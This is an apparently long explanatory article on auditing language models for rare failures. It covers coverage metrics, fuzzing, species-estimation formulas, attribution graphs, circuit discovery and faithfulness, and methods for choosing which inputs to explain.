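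More recently, Ren, Song and colleagues tested seven coverage measures on older language models, including Llama-2 and BERT, in *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026). They started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 harmlessly altered inputs or 5,000 inputs altered so that the model made mistakes. The inputs that caused mistakes raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the harmless ones did. Almost all the increase came from adding new text of any kind.

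The measures were better at detecting variety. In 44 of 56 cases, they correctly ranked an ordinary test set above sets made by slightly altering a small part of it. An auditor could therefore use coverage to notice that a thousand machine-written tests are nearly identical. Coverage would be less useful in the running example, where a conversation that fails may activate nearly the same neurons as the 99 similar ones that pass.

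Single neurons may simply be the wrong units. Researchers can train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many "features", each active on few inputs and ideally with a recognisable meaning. *Less is Enough* (2026) measures coverage by counting which of the features relevant to a task occur in a set of texts. It uses this to choose varied training data, so it does not show whether the same count would help to find failures. (A later section considers grouping inputs by the mechanism behind the answer.)

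### Covering meanings and rewarding variety

Auditors can also group inputs by meaning. A program converts each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that inputs with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering method then uses these embeddings to divide the inputs into groups, and the auditor tests some from each.

Very few tests can be enough to cover every such cluster. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues applied one clustering method to a standard collection of 10,000 test images and obtained 40 clusters, which 40 images were enough to cover. Those 40 can't be expected to reveal every mistake that the other 9,960 might. The researchers also describe a method that covers combinations of the numbers in an embedding, and say that its scores correlate strongly with fault detection.

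Clusters help find rare failures if one cluster happens to match the cause. In the shop's chatbot, questions about foreign currencies would probably form their own cluster. If the chatbot instead failed whenever a message contained two dates, the failures would be scattered across clusters about deliveries, refunds and opening hours.

An auditor can also group tests by the requirements in a written specification. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) does this with the prompt for a piece of software. It measures how improbable each test is under a language model, then measures again after drawing the model's attention to one requirement. If the test becomes sufficiently more probable, it counts as covering that requirement. An auditor could try something similar with the rules in a chatbot's instructions, although a test that concerns the right rule may still be too easy to make the chatbot break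 it.

A *diversity-seeking search* keeps any input that produces new behaviour, whereas the searches in an earlier section favour inputs that come closer to a failure. Software engineers use diversity-seeking searches in *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs.

Suppose a program fails only when an input meets three unusual conditions, and a random alteration has a 1-in-100 chance of meeting each. Meeting all three at once takes about a million attempts. If the search saves each input that meets one more condition and keeps altering it, 300 attempts are enough on average. But the search has to recognize each condition as new, and it must not spend most of its time on new behavior that doesn't lead to the failure.

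Ren and colleagues tried this with text. They began with 1,000 inputs and altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. If an altered input raised neuron coverage without causing a mistake, the program kept it to alter again. The table shows how many of 10,000 altered inputs changed the model's answer when it should have stayed the same.

| How the program chose inputs to alter further | Inputs that caused a mistake |
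|---|---|
| Without coverage | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage as in *DeepXplore* | 1,604 |
| Three coverage measures together | 2,045 |

The gain from *DeepXplore*'s measure alone is small enough to be due to chance. The three measures together found 29% more mistakes, a better result than Harel-Canada and colleagues obtained. One possible reason is that Ren and colleagues used coverage only to decide which texts to alter next, and did not treat unusual network activity as a goal in itself.

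Mistakes were common in this experiment even without guidance. If the same 29% improvement applied to the running example, 20,000 tests would contain 0.26 failures on average instead of 0.2, and the chance of seeing at least one would rise from 18% to 23%.

### Estimating what the tests have not yet found

The auditor eventually has to decide whether more tests of the same sort are worthwhile. Ecologists face a similar decision when they count insect species in a rainforest. If nearly every insect they catch belongs to a species they have already caught, there are probably few new species left to find. If many species have turned up only once, they have probably missed others.

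Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this reasoning to fuzzing. Each test is like a caught insect, and each type of behaviour is a species. The *Good–Turing estimator* gives the chance that the next test will show a new type:

U ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of tests so far and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once.

This works because any one of the n tests can be treated as the last. That test would have revealed a new type only if no other test showed the same type, which means the type occurs exactly once in the whole set. This is true of a fraction f₁/n of the tests.

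Suppose an auditor grades 20,000 random conversations with a model and finds 30 failures, which fall into 12 types. Four types occur once, two occur twice, and the other six account for the remaining 22 failures. The estimated chance that the next conversation will show a new type of failure is 4/20,000, or 1 in 5,000. With 10 million conversations a day, users would encounter about 2,000 failures a day of types the auditor has never seen.

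Ecologists also estimate the total number of species. The *Chao1* formula adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already seen, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of types seen exactly once and exactly twice. Here that gives 12 + 16/4 = 16 types, so about four remain undiscovered. Both estimates are rough because the counts are so small.

Böhme tried the method on a program that reads images. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths through the program had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million. Without this estimate, a tester might look at the time since the last new path appeared. That time fell from about 18 minutes at 12 hours to 31 seconds at 24 hours, which wrongly suggests that new paths were becoming easier to find.

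The estimated number of paths was less steady. Böhme's counts after 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370, and those after 24 hours imply about 5,200. By the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. So the 12-hour estimate was probably too high, and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low.

One reason may be that the fuzzer broke the estimators' assumption that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution. A fuzzer changes what it tries next based on what it has found. Böhme nevertheless found the estimates reasonably accurate across six programs. The estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate, so a low U is not evidence about other inputs.

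The result also depends on how the auditor sorts failures into types. If the auditor treats the four types seen once as variants of the others, f₁ and the estimate both fall to zero. If the auditor treats all 30 failures as different types, the estimate rises to 30/20,000, which is the whole failure rate. Graders' false alarms can also inflate the estimate, because they often look like new types of failure. If two of the four were false alarms, the estimate would be twice what it should be.

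*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that when no test has exposed an error, the Good–Turing estimate puts an upper limit on the chance that the next test will expose one. The limit holds only if the auditor also sorts the passing tests into types, so that a first failure would count as one new type among many. In the running example, an auditor who counted only types of failure would usually get f₁ = 0 and estimate the risk as zero, although the model fails 100 times a day.

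Suppose this auditor sorts all 20,000 passing answers by behaviour and finds 400 types that occur exactly once. The estimated limit, f₁/n, is then 400/20,000, or 2%, while the rule of three gives 3/n, or 0.015%. The rule of three gives the lower figure whenever more than three types occur exactly once, but it requires a grader that recognises every failure. For a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, the auditor may have only the 2% figure, and even that assumes the failure would look different from the behaviour already seen.

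## How far does an explanation of one input reach?

An auditor who explains single answers hopes to learn about untested inputs. If a chatbot gets a refund right because it looks up the day's exchange rate, it will probably get other refunds right too, but it probably won't if it has only memorised one common price. However, the explanation helps with other inputs only if the model handles them in the same way.

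### Building an attribution graph

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP processes the information at each token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a method that describes the computation in terms of features instead of neurons. For each prompt, the method produces an *attribution graph*.

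1. Train a second network to imitate the outputs of the MLPs using features, of which only a few are active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features, with about 235 active per token. Putting this network in place of the MLPs gives a "replacement model".
2. Fit the replacement to one prompt. The researchers run the original model, fix the attention at the values it used, and add an error term wherever the imitation differs from the real MLP output. The replacement now gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.
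3. Draw the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from node s to node t has strength a_s × w, where a_s is the activity of s and w is the weight of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.
4. Prune the graph, which can have millions of edges. Removing the least influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.
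5. Label the remaining features, and group those that play the same part.
6. Suppress or reverse a group of features in the original model, and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

In one example, a small research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had a path from each of the last three words of the name to features for that word's first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG". Reversing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA" features, as predicted.

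The predictions are less reliable in detail. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path handled the final digits and others handled the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with how much removing one feature affected the other. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later.

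### What one graph leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues compare the fitted replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. They describe their graphs as only "locally valid", though they would like to find connections that hold on every input.

Even for the prompt it was built from, a graph can match the model's output exactly and explain very little, because error terms make up whatever the imitation misses. The researchers tried a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace what had led to the refusal. They suspect that the imitation works poorly on text so unlike ordinary prompts. This is a problem for audits of rare failures, which may well come from unusual text.

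Holding the attention fixed leaves other steps out of the graph. The model was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended and correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature for the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on where the model attended.

The graphs also omit inactive features, though a model can give an answer because a feature is inactive. Claude has features that promote "can't answer", and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". An auditor who has only passing answers may have no such prompts to compare, and whatever would cause a failure may be inactive in all of those answers.

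Each graph also explains only one quantity, usually the probability of the next token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built graphs for the score of a simple classifier that detects toxic content from a model's internal activity. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in these graphs cut the average toxicity score from 103 to 41 without changing the next token. Removing the features found only in the next-token graphs changed the token every time but hardly affected the score. An explanation of a harmless reply may therefore leave out how the model recognised an insult in the prompt.

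### Finding the circuit in the model itself

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) study the original model rather than the replacement model. They look for a small set of connections among its attention heads and MLPs that is enough to reproduce its answer to one question. They make a corrupted version of the question without the key information. For each connection, they then estimate how much the answer would change if that connection carried its value from the corrupted version, and they keep the connections with the highest scores.

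To measure how well the circuit reproduces the answer, they calculate

faithfulness = 1 − |L_model − L_circuit| / |L_model − L_corrupted|,

where L is usually how strongly the correct option is favoured over the others. Negative results count as zero. If the model favours the correct option by 0.8, the circuit by 0.5, and the model on the corrupted question by 0, the faithfulness is 1 − 0.3/0.8, or about 0.63.

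Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found using a paraphrase of a question sometimes reproduced the model's answer to the original when the circuit found using the original did not. For each question, they built one circuit from the original wording and one from each of nine paraphrases, then kept the one that worked best on the original. On multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of a small Llama model's connections reached an average faithfulness of 0.6. Circuits built from the original question alone needed about 52% of the connections to match that.

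A circuit selected in this way might reproduce one answer by coincidence. To check this, Wu and Barez compared the circuits for one question with a circuit built from 1,000 similar questions. Each had 500 of the model's 32,491 connections, and 66 connections appeared in all of them, far more than chance would produce. This suggests that the circuits share a common core, but the evidence comes from a single question. A stronger check would run the selected circuit on paraphrases that weren't used to select it.

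### One task, several families of circuits

Paraphrases of a question share part of a circuit, which is unsurprising because they have the same meaning. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) investigated whether different prompts for the same task also share part of a circuit. In their task, the model completes a sentence such as "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" with the recipient's name.

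The study used 3,000 prompts, with 100 examples for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. It traced a separate circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly. Its method identifies the signals that made each attention head attend to a particular token. Attribution graphs leave these signals out.

None of the three models had a single circuit for the task, but each had groups of prompts with similar circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording, and the order of the names made little difference. In Gemma-2 2B, wording and name order both had only a weak effect. An auditor therefore can't assume that a grouping found in one model will hold in another.

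The signals may explain why GPT-2's circuits divide by name order. If the recipient's name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", several heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and a later head uses that mark to select it. If the recipient's name comes first, the model relies on more general clues about repeated structure. The same head copies the name to the output in both cases, but it receives very different signals. These descriptions are tentative because another language model wrote them. In the researchers' test, 63% of GPT-2's signals had a meaningful description, compared with only 31% of Gemma's.

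Franco and colleagues suggest using one typical circuit to represent each family. But the families come only from correct answers, so they do not show whether a wrong answer uses one of the same circuits.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Two circuits can look different but work the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which the model has to produce D after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a fifth condition, a mixture weighted by how often each word occurs in real text. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

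The circuits seemed specialised when judged by their connections. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. But even repeated extractions from one band differed a great deal. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38% of their combined connections, compared with 37% for circuits from different bands.

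The researchers then tested what the differences did. They started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one. If the added connections were really specialised, they should help mainly on their own condition. The researchers calculated

transfer efficiency = (average gain in accuracy on the other conditions) / (gain on its own condition).

A transfer efficiency of 1 means the connections help as much on other conditions as on their own, and a value near 0 means they are specialised. In the largest model, the connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest transfer efficiency, at 81%.

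In a separate test, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the whole model on words from one band and replaced part of its internal activity with activity from another run, on words from either the same band or a different one. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activity at least 94% of the time, and it hardly mattered whether the bands matched. The researchers call the apparent difference between the circuits "phantom specialization". They suggest that the model has several interchangeable routes and that the extraction method keeps one more or less arbitrarily.

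To check that the test could detect circuits that are not interchangeable, they also tried it on a case with a known difference. They trained small models on a task in which the first token tells the model either to copy from the prompt or to use a memorised table. In six of these models, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged only the copying, and disabling the MLPs after that layer damaged only the use of the table. The same procedure gave a transfer efficiency of about −0.06, so connections specific to one method did not help with the other.

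The study covers only one family of small models and varies only how common the words are, though a partial repeat with a grammar task also found high transfer, from 94% to 99%. The known difference was deliberately sharp, so the procedure might still miss two methods that overlap in a real model. The main test could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own condition only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The effect of a special mechanism that mattered in one input out of 1,000 would be far too small to detect.

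Complete circuits also transferred less evenly than the added connections. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored 72% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and the pattern mostly reversed in the grammar task. Still, an auditor who explains only common inputs could miss connections that matter for rarer ones.

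### Testing reach by function

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another. Some of the families may therefore not be distinct. But a transfer test that keeps or removes whole connections could also miss a real difference. For example, GPT-2 used the same head for both name orders with very different signals going in, which such a test could miss because the connection is present either way. Franco and colleagues' groups were most clearly separated when they compared the signals as well as the connections.

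An auditor therefore has to judge how far an explanation reaches by testing whether it predicts what happens when someone alters the model's computation on other inputs, not by comparing pictures of circuits. Suppose the explanation of one correct refund is that the chatbot reads the currency from the order record. The auditor could take a random sample of other refund conversations, replace the internal signal for the currency with one from a different order, and check whether the refund amounts change accordingly. If they change in only half of the conversations, the explanation covers at most about half of refunds.

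The test must also remove everything that the explanation leaves out. Many studies let each selected component keep all its outgoing connections, including those outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this added 22 to 85 percentage points to the apparent accuracy of the connections shared by all five conditions.

### Why a good average says little about rare inputs

Researchers have mostly judged circuits by how well they match the model on average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked instead for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. One circuit performed the same kind of name task that Franco and colleagues later used, one predicted the next parameter in the description of a Python function, and one completed a range of years with a later year.

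For each task they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts, which supplied the values for everything outside the circuit. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's, which is zero if the two match. If the model is certain of one answer, a divergence of d means the circuit gives that answer a probability of e^−d.

| Divergence from the full model | Names | Python parameters | Years |
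|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Exceeded by 1% of pairs | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Worst of a million pairs | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of an answer, the average divergence on the name task would mean that the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 170, and the worst divergence would mean about 1 in 2 million. Many of the worst cases were ordinary sentences in which somebody gives a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The prompts used only eight objects, so there could be exceptions with other objects that the test couldn't find. The circuit for the year task did much better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

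This test was harsher than the circuits' earlier ones because a prompt and its corrupted version could differ in the object and place as well as the names. In the original data for the name task, only the names differed. The added differences may explain some of the poor averages, but an auditor who wants to apply a circuit to varied conversations needs it to work despite such differences.

An explanation can have a low average error and still be badly wrong on many inputs. If each input is scored from 0, where the explanation matches the model, to 1, where it is completely wrong, and the average score is m, then the share of inputs that score at least t can be as large as m/t. With an average of 0.01, the explanation could be at least half wrong on 2% of inputs, which is 200,000 conversations a day in the running example. The average would have to be below 0.000005 to ensure that the explanation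 is at least half wrong on no more than 1 in 100,000 inputs.

An explanation could also be completely wrong about the failure-prone kind, which makes up 1 in 1,000 conversations, and perfect on all other traffic, and its average match would be 99.9%. If it were wrong only about the conversations that actually fail, the average would be 99.999%.

Looking at the worst scores is more informative, but it takes about 300 random inputs to have a 95% chance of including one of the worst 1% of mismatches, the same number as the rule of three requires. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a formula that sets aside the few highest scores, which gives a tighter limit but needs more inputs. With their settings, it takes 1,049 inputs to bound the score exceeded by 1% of inputs. Their million pairs provide much less information for this purpose than a million inputs would, because they reuse the same 1,000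 prompts.

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region without sampling. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect a model and its circuit to the same input and use a program called a verifier to check that

|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region,

where δ is the largest difference they will accept. Their experiments use image models, and the regions consist of small changes to chosen images. They found that tiny changes could break circuits that earlier methods had checked only on samples. But a proof about small changes to one image does not cover a different image, and the experiments did not include language models. (A later section covers compact proofs, which aim at claims about a whole input distribution.)

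Checking an existing circuit on a new input is much less work than finding one, since it takes only a few runs of the model and no human judgement. In the running example, an auditor could check a circuit on all 20,000 sampled conversations. If the circuit failed to match the model on every conversation of the failure-prone kind, about 20 mismatches would appear even though every answer passed. These would stand out only if the circuit matched the model almost everywhere else. If the circuit failed to match only on the conversations where the model fails, the sample would contain 0.2 mismatches on average, the same as the expected number of failures.

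## Which inputs should be explained?

A model can grade a conversation in seconds, but an expert may need about two hours to work through one attribution graph. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, take the two-hour figure from a 2025 panel of researchers who use the method. At that rate, the 100 explanations in the running example would take one person five working weeks.

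Most of this time goes to interpretation. Even a short factual prompt can produce a graph with 600 to 5,000 features, and someone has to work out what each feature does and which ones belong together. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to describe each feature from texts that activate it and then sort the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph cut down to its 40 to 80 most influential features, and about 60 cents for a graph with 585 features.

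The program was tested on 100 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which a model can answer by first working out the state. The program found a group of features for that step in 97 of the 100 graphs. But on arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier researchers had found.

Other automated methods compare well with human labelling, at least on simple questions. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) grouped features by their causes and effects across prompts about state capitals. Machine-written labels predicted what activates each group about as well as human labels did, and predicted the group's effect on the output better. Birardi and Paulo's program groups features by fixed rules, taking 14 to 24 minutes per graph on one graphics processor. They tested the groups by suppressing the features for one state and boosting those for Texas,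 which made the model answer "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states, compared with 38 when people had made the groups. Only 19% of similar swaps between painters worked, even counting the best of several versions of each swap.

At Patel and colleagues' prices, labelling graphs for all 20,000 graded conversations would cost $1,000 to $12,000, plus the cost of computing the graphs. But each graph covers only one token of an answer, and an auditor still has to decide which graphs to read. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, used another model to pick out ten, and found two of those interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". This suggests that the model was already planning to name a river, but the example has nothing to do with failures.

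### Random cases, failures and near misses

A random sample of 100 conversations shows how the model handles ordinary traffic in its natural proportions. Any other selection would need reweighting to show this. But in the running example, a random sample has only a 9.5% chance of including any conversation of the failure-prone kind, and a 0.1% chance of including an actual failure.

An auditor who already has some failures can explain those. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad image classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, including two mistakes in which it had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Twelve people suggested that the classifier might be using the snow. After seeing explanations of its predictions, 25 did, and the number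 who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

A failing input has many features unrelated to the failure. The auditor can narrow them down with a *contrast pair*, two inputs that differ in one detail, only one of which fails. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright notice, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting the notice out of a horse picture made the classifier much less confident, which shows that the notice mattered in that picture. Adding a notice to a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse", which shows that the notice could also cause a mistake.

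When a model's answers vary from one run to the next, the auditor has to compare failure rates instead of single answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that explained a short piece of code correctly step by step, but then stated the wrong range for the result about 87% of the time. For each suspected cause of such a mistake, the paper lists an edit to the prompt and the measured change in the failure rate, including edits that made no difference. Rare failures require more answers to test. If a conversation fails once in 100 answers, the auditor needs about 300 passing answers to the edited version to show that the edit lowered the rate.

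If the sample contains no failures, the auditor can explain near misses, such as passing answers to the prompts with the highest estimated failure probability. Suppose every conversation of the failure-prone kind fails once in 100 answers. If the estimates are good, the 20 such conversations in the sample will rank near the top, and the auditor will cover them all by explaining the 100 highest-ranked answers. As before, this doesn't work if one in 100 conversations of this kind always fails and the others never do.

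An auditor who already has an explanation can look for inputs on which it predicts the model's behaviour badly. Some bad predictions have uninteresting causes. In tests by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, the worst cases for the circuit that completes a range of years had a late starting year, such as 94, which leaves few correct answers. The corrupted prompt that supplied the values outside the circuit had an early year, such as 01, which allows almost any answer, so a large mismatch was predictable. For Python functions, seven of the ten worst cases shared one corrupted prompt, which made the circuit predict the parameter "file" even though the original prompt did not contain it. The researchers suspect that this corrupted prompt activates an important part of the model that the circuit leaves out. An auditor should try several corrupted prompts before spending two hours on a new explanation.

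### Choosing a small set that covers the main features

The auditor may also want a few typical examples of each way the model works. Ribeiro and colleagues designed *SP-LIME* to choose them. It builds on LIME, which explains a classifier's decision about a text by removing random words and recording how the output changes. LIME then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting versions close to the original most heavily. The explanation is a short list of words with their weights. SP-LIME chooses B of these explanations for a person to read.

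1. Explain every candidate input. Let W_ij be the size of the weight of feature j (here, a word) in the explanation of input i.
2. Give each feature an importance I_j = √(Σ W_ij), summed over all inputs i.
3. Choose the input whose explanation contains features with the highest total importance.
4. Add the input that contributes the most importance from features not yet covered, and repeat until there are B inputs.

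This "greedy" procedure does not always find the best set, but it covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible total importance.

For example, suppose that in 100 explanations, "price" appears 64 times, "date" 36 times and "currency" four times, each time with a weight of 1. Their importances are 8, 6 and 2. If the first explanation chosen covers both "price" and "date", the second will cover "currency". Two explanations chosen at random would include "currency" only 8% of the time.

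Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The first was right on 94.0% of test posts from the same discussion groups as its training data but only 57.3% of new web pages, because it relied on irrelevant words, such as those in the posts' headers. The second was right on 88.6% of the posts and 69.0% of the web pages. People saw explanations for a few documents and judged which classifier would do better in real use. When the documents were chosen at random, 75% answered correctly, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), and more did when SP-LIME chose them.

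The same survey points out that SP-LIME has to explain every candidate before choosing any. It therefore saves the reader time but doesn't reduce the computation needed for the explanations. In the running example, a feature found only in the failure-prone kind would appear in about 20 of 20,000 explanations. If all weights were 1, its importance would be √20, or about 4.5, compared with 141 for a feature that appears in every explanation. The square root helps, since 4.5 is 3% of 141 while 20 is 0.1% of 20,000. But the feature still competes for the 100 places with every other rare feature, most of which have nothing to do with failures.

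### Grouping explanations by similarity

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, a method that clusters explanations so that a person can inspect each cluster instead of every explanation.

1. For each image, make a heatmap that shows how much each part contributed to the classifier's answer.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size and shape.
3. Measure how similar they are to one another, and use the similarities to divide them into clusters.
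4. Look for large gaps between successive eigenvalues, which are numbers calculated from the similarities. A large gap suggests clearly separate clusters, which a person then examines.

For the horse pictures, SpRAy found four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings. In the other two, it relied on the copyright notice, with upright pictures in one cluster and wide pictures in the other. A single mechanism can therefore produce more than one cluster, because the same cue can produce different heatmaps when it appears in different places.

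SpRAy also found a problem that the researchers had missed when they checked heatmaps by hand. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was usually plain blue like the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers. Both this network and the horse classifier had scored well on ordinary tests, so the explanations exposed bad reasons behind correct answers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the method to score automatically how strongly each category of images suggests reliance on irrelevant cues. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.)

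A few good explanations cannot rule out this kind of problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that single heatmaps do not show that a model consistently avoids irrelevant cues. Clusters give a broader view, but they can hide rare cases. If an auditor divided 20,000 explanations into 100 clusters of 200, and the 20 explanations of failure-prone inputs all fell into one cluster, a random member of that cluster would be one of those 20 only one time in ten.

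### Grouping inputs by mechanism

Researchers who look for circuits often assume that a model handles every example of a task in the same way. They score each connection in the network on many examples, average the scores, and keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows that this method can combine several mechanisms into one circuit without any visible sign of a problem.

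Llama-3.1-8B received a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. The table shows how well three circuits, each with 5% of the model's connections, reproduced its behaviour. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a baseline with the whole circuit disabled.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on additions | Score on boxes |
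|---|---|---|
| Additions only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% appeared only in the circuit for additions and 55% only in the circuit for boxes. An auditor who saw only the last row would miss this and might conclude that one mechanism handles both tasks.

The same problem can occur within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither did. On Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found from questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

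Their remedy, *data-driven circuit discovery*, groups the examples before looking for circuits.

1. Score how much each connection contributes to the model's answer on each example.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each pattern of marks to 20 numbers, and put examples with similar numbers in the same group.
4. Find a separate circuit for each group with any standard method, and test it on examples from all the groups.

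On mixtures of different tasks, every group contained examples of only one task. Results within a single task were less clear. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit had worked on the other variant, the method mostly put the two variants in different groups. In four of the seven, the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two when the examples were divided at random. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The program made too many groups when it set the number itself, so the researchers gave it the number of variants, which an auditor would not know.

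Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test. This is sensible because circuits that look different can do the same job, as with the prompt families described earlier. They also warn that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that few examples use. For instance, a connection that scores 1 on one example in 1,000 and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.001, which is a tenth of the average for a connection that scores 0.01 on every example.

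Grouping is unlikely to solve this if the sample contains too few examples of the rare mechanism. In the running example, 1,000 random conversations would include about one of the failure-prone kind, too few to form a group. The auditor can instead sample equal numbers from many kinds of conversation. Group sizes would no longer reflect how common each mechanism is, but a rare mechanism would be more likely to get its own group.

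### How the choice of inputs can create a false explanation

To find out what a neuron does, researchers often look at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for BERT, an early Google language model. In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described somebody taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a convincing explanation that did not hold for the others.

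Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Two people both found a pattern in 80% of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons that nobody would expect to have a meaning. Both readers found patterns in 82% of the sets of most extreme sentences for these directions, about as often as for real neurons. BERT gives similar sentences similar internal activity, so the most extreme sentences in any direction often resemble one another. Each collection of text also covers only part of the language, so its most extreme sentences have a pattern specific to that collection.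 The readers' imagination probably contributed too, since one person reported 40 patterns in 25 sets and another only 23 in 40. The researchers did find some directions with a consistent meaning across collections, and they recommend testing explanations on several collections.

An auditor can make a similar mistake by treating a feature as the cause of failures because it is active in all of them. Suppose ten failures all involve refunds, and a feature for delivery dates is active in every one. If that feature is active in 90% of all refund conversations, there is a 35% chance that it would be active in all ten even if it had nothing to do with the failures. Comparing the failures with refund conversations that passed would be fairer than comparing them with passing conversations about other subjects.

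Strongly activating inputs show only a small part of what a neuron does. In an image network studied in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), the 100 most activating images accounted for about 1.5% of a neuron's total effect on average.

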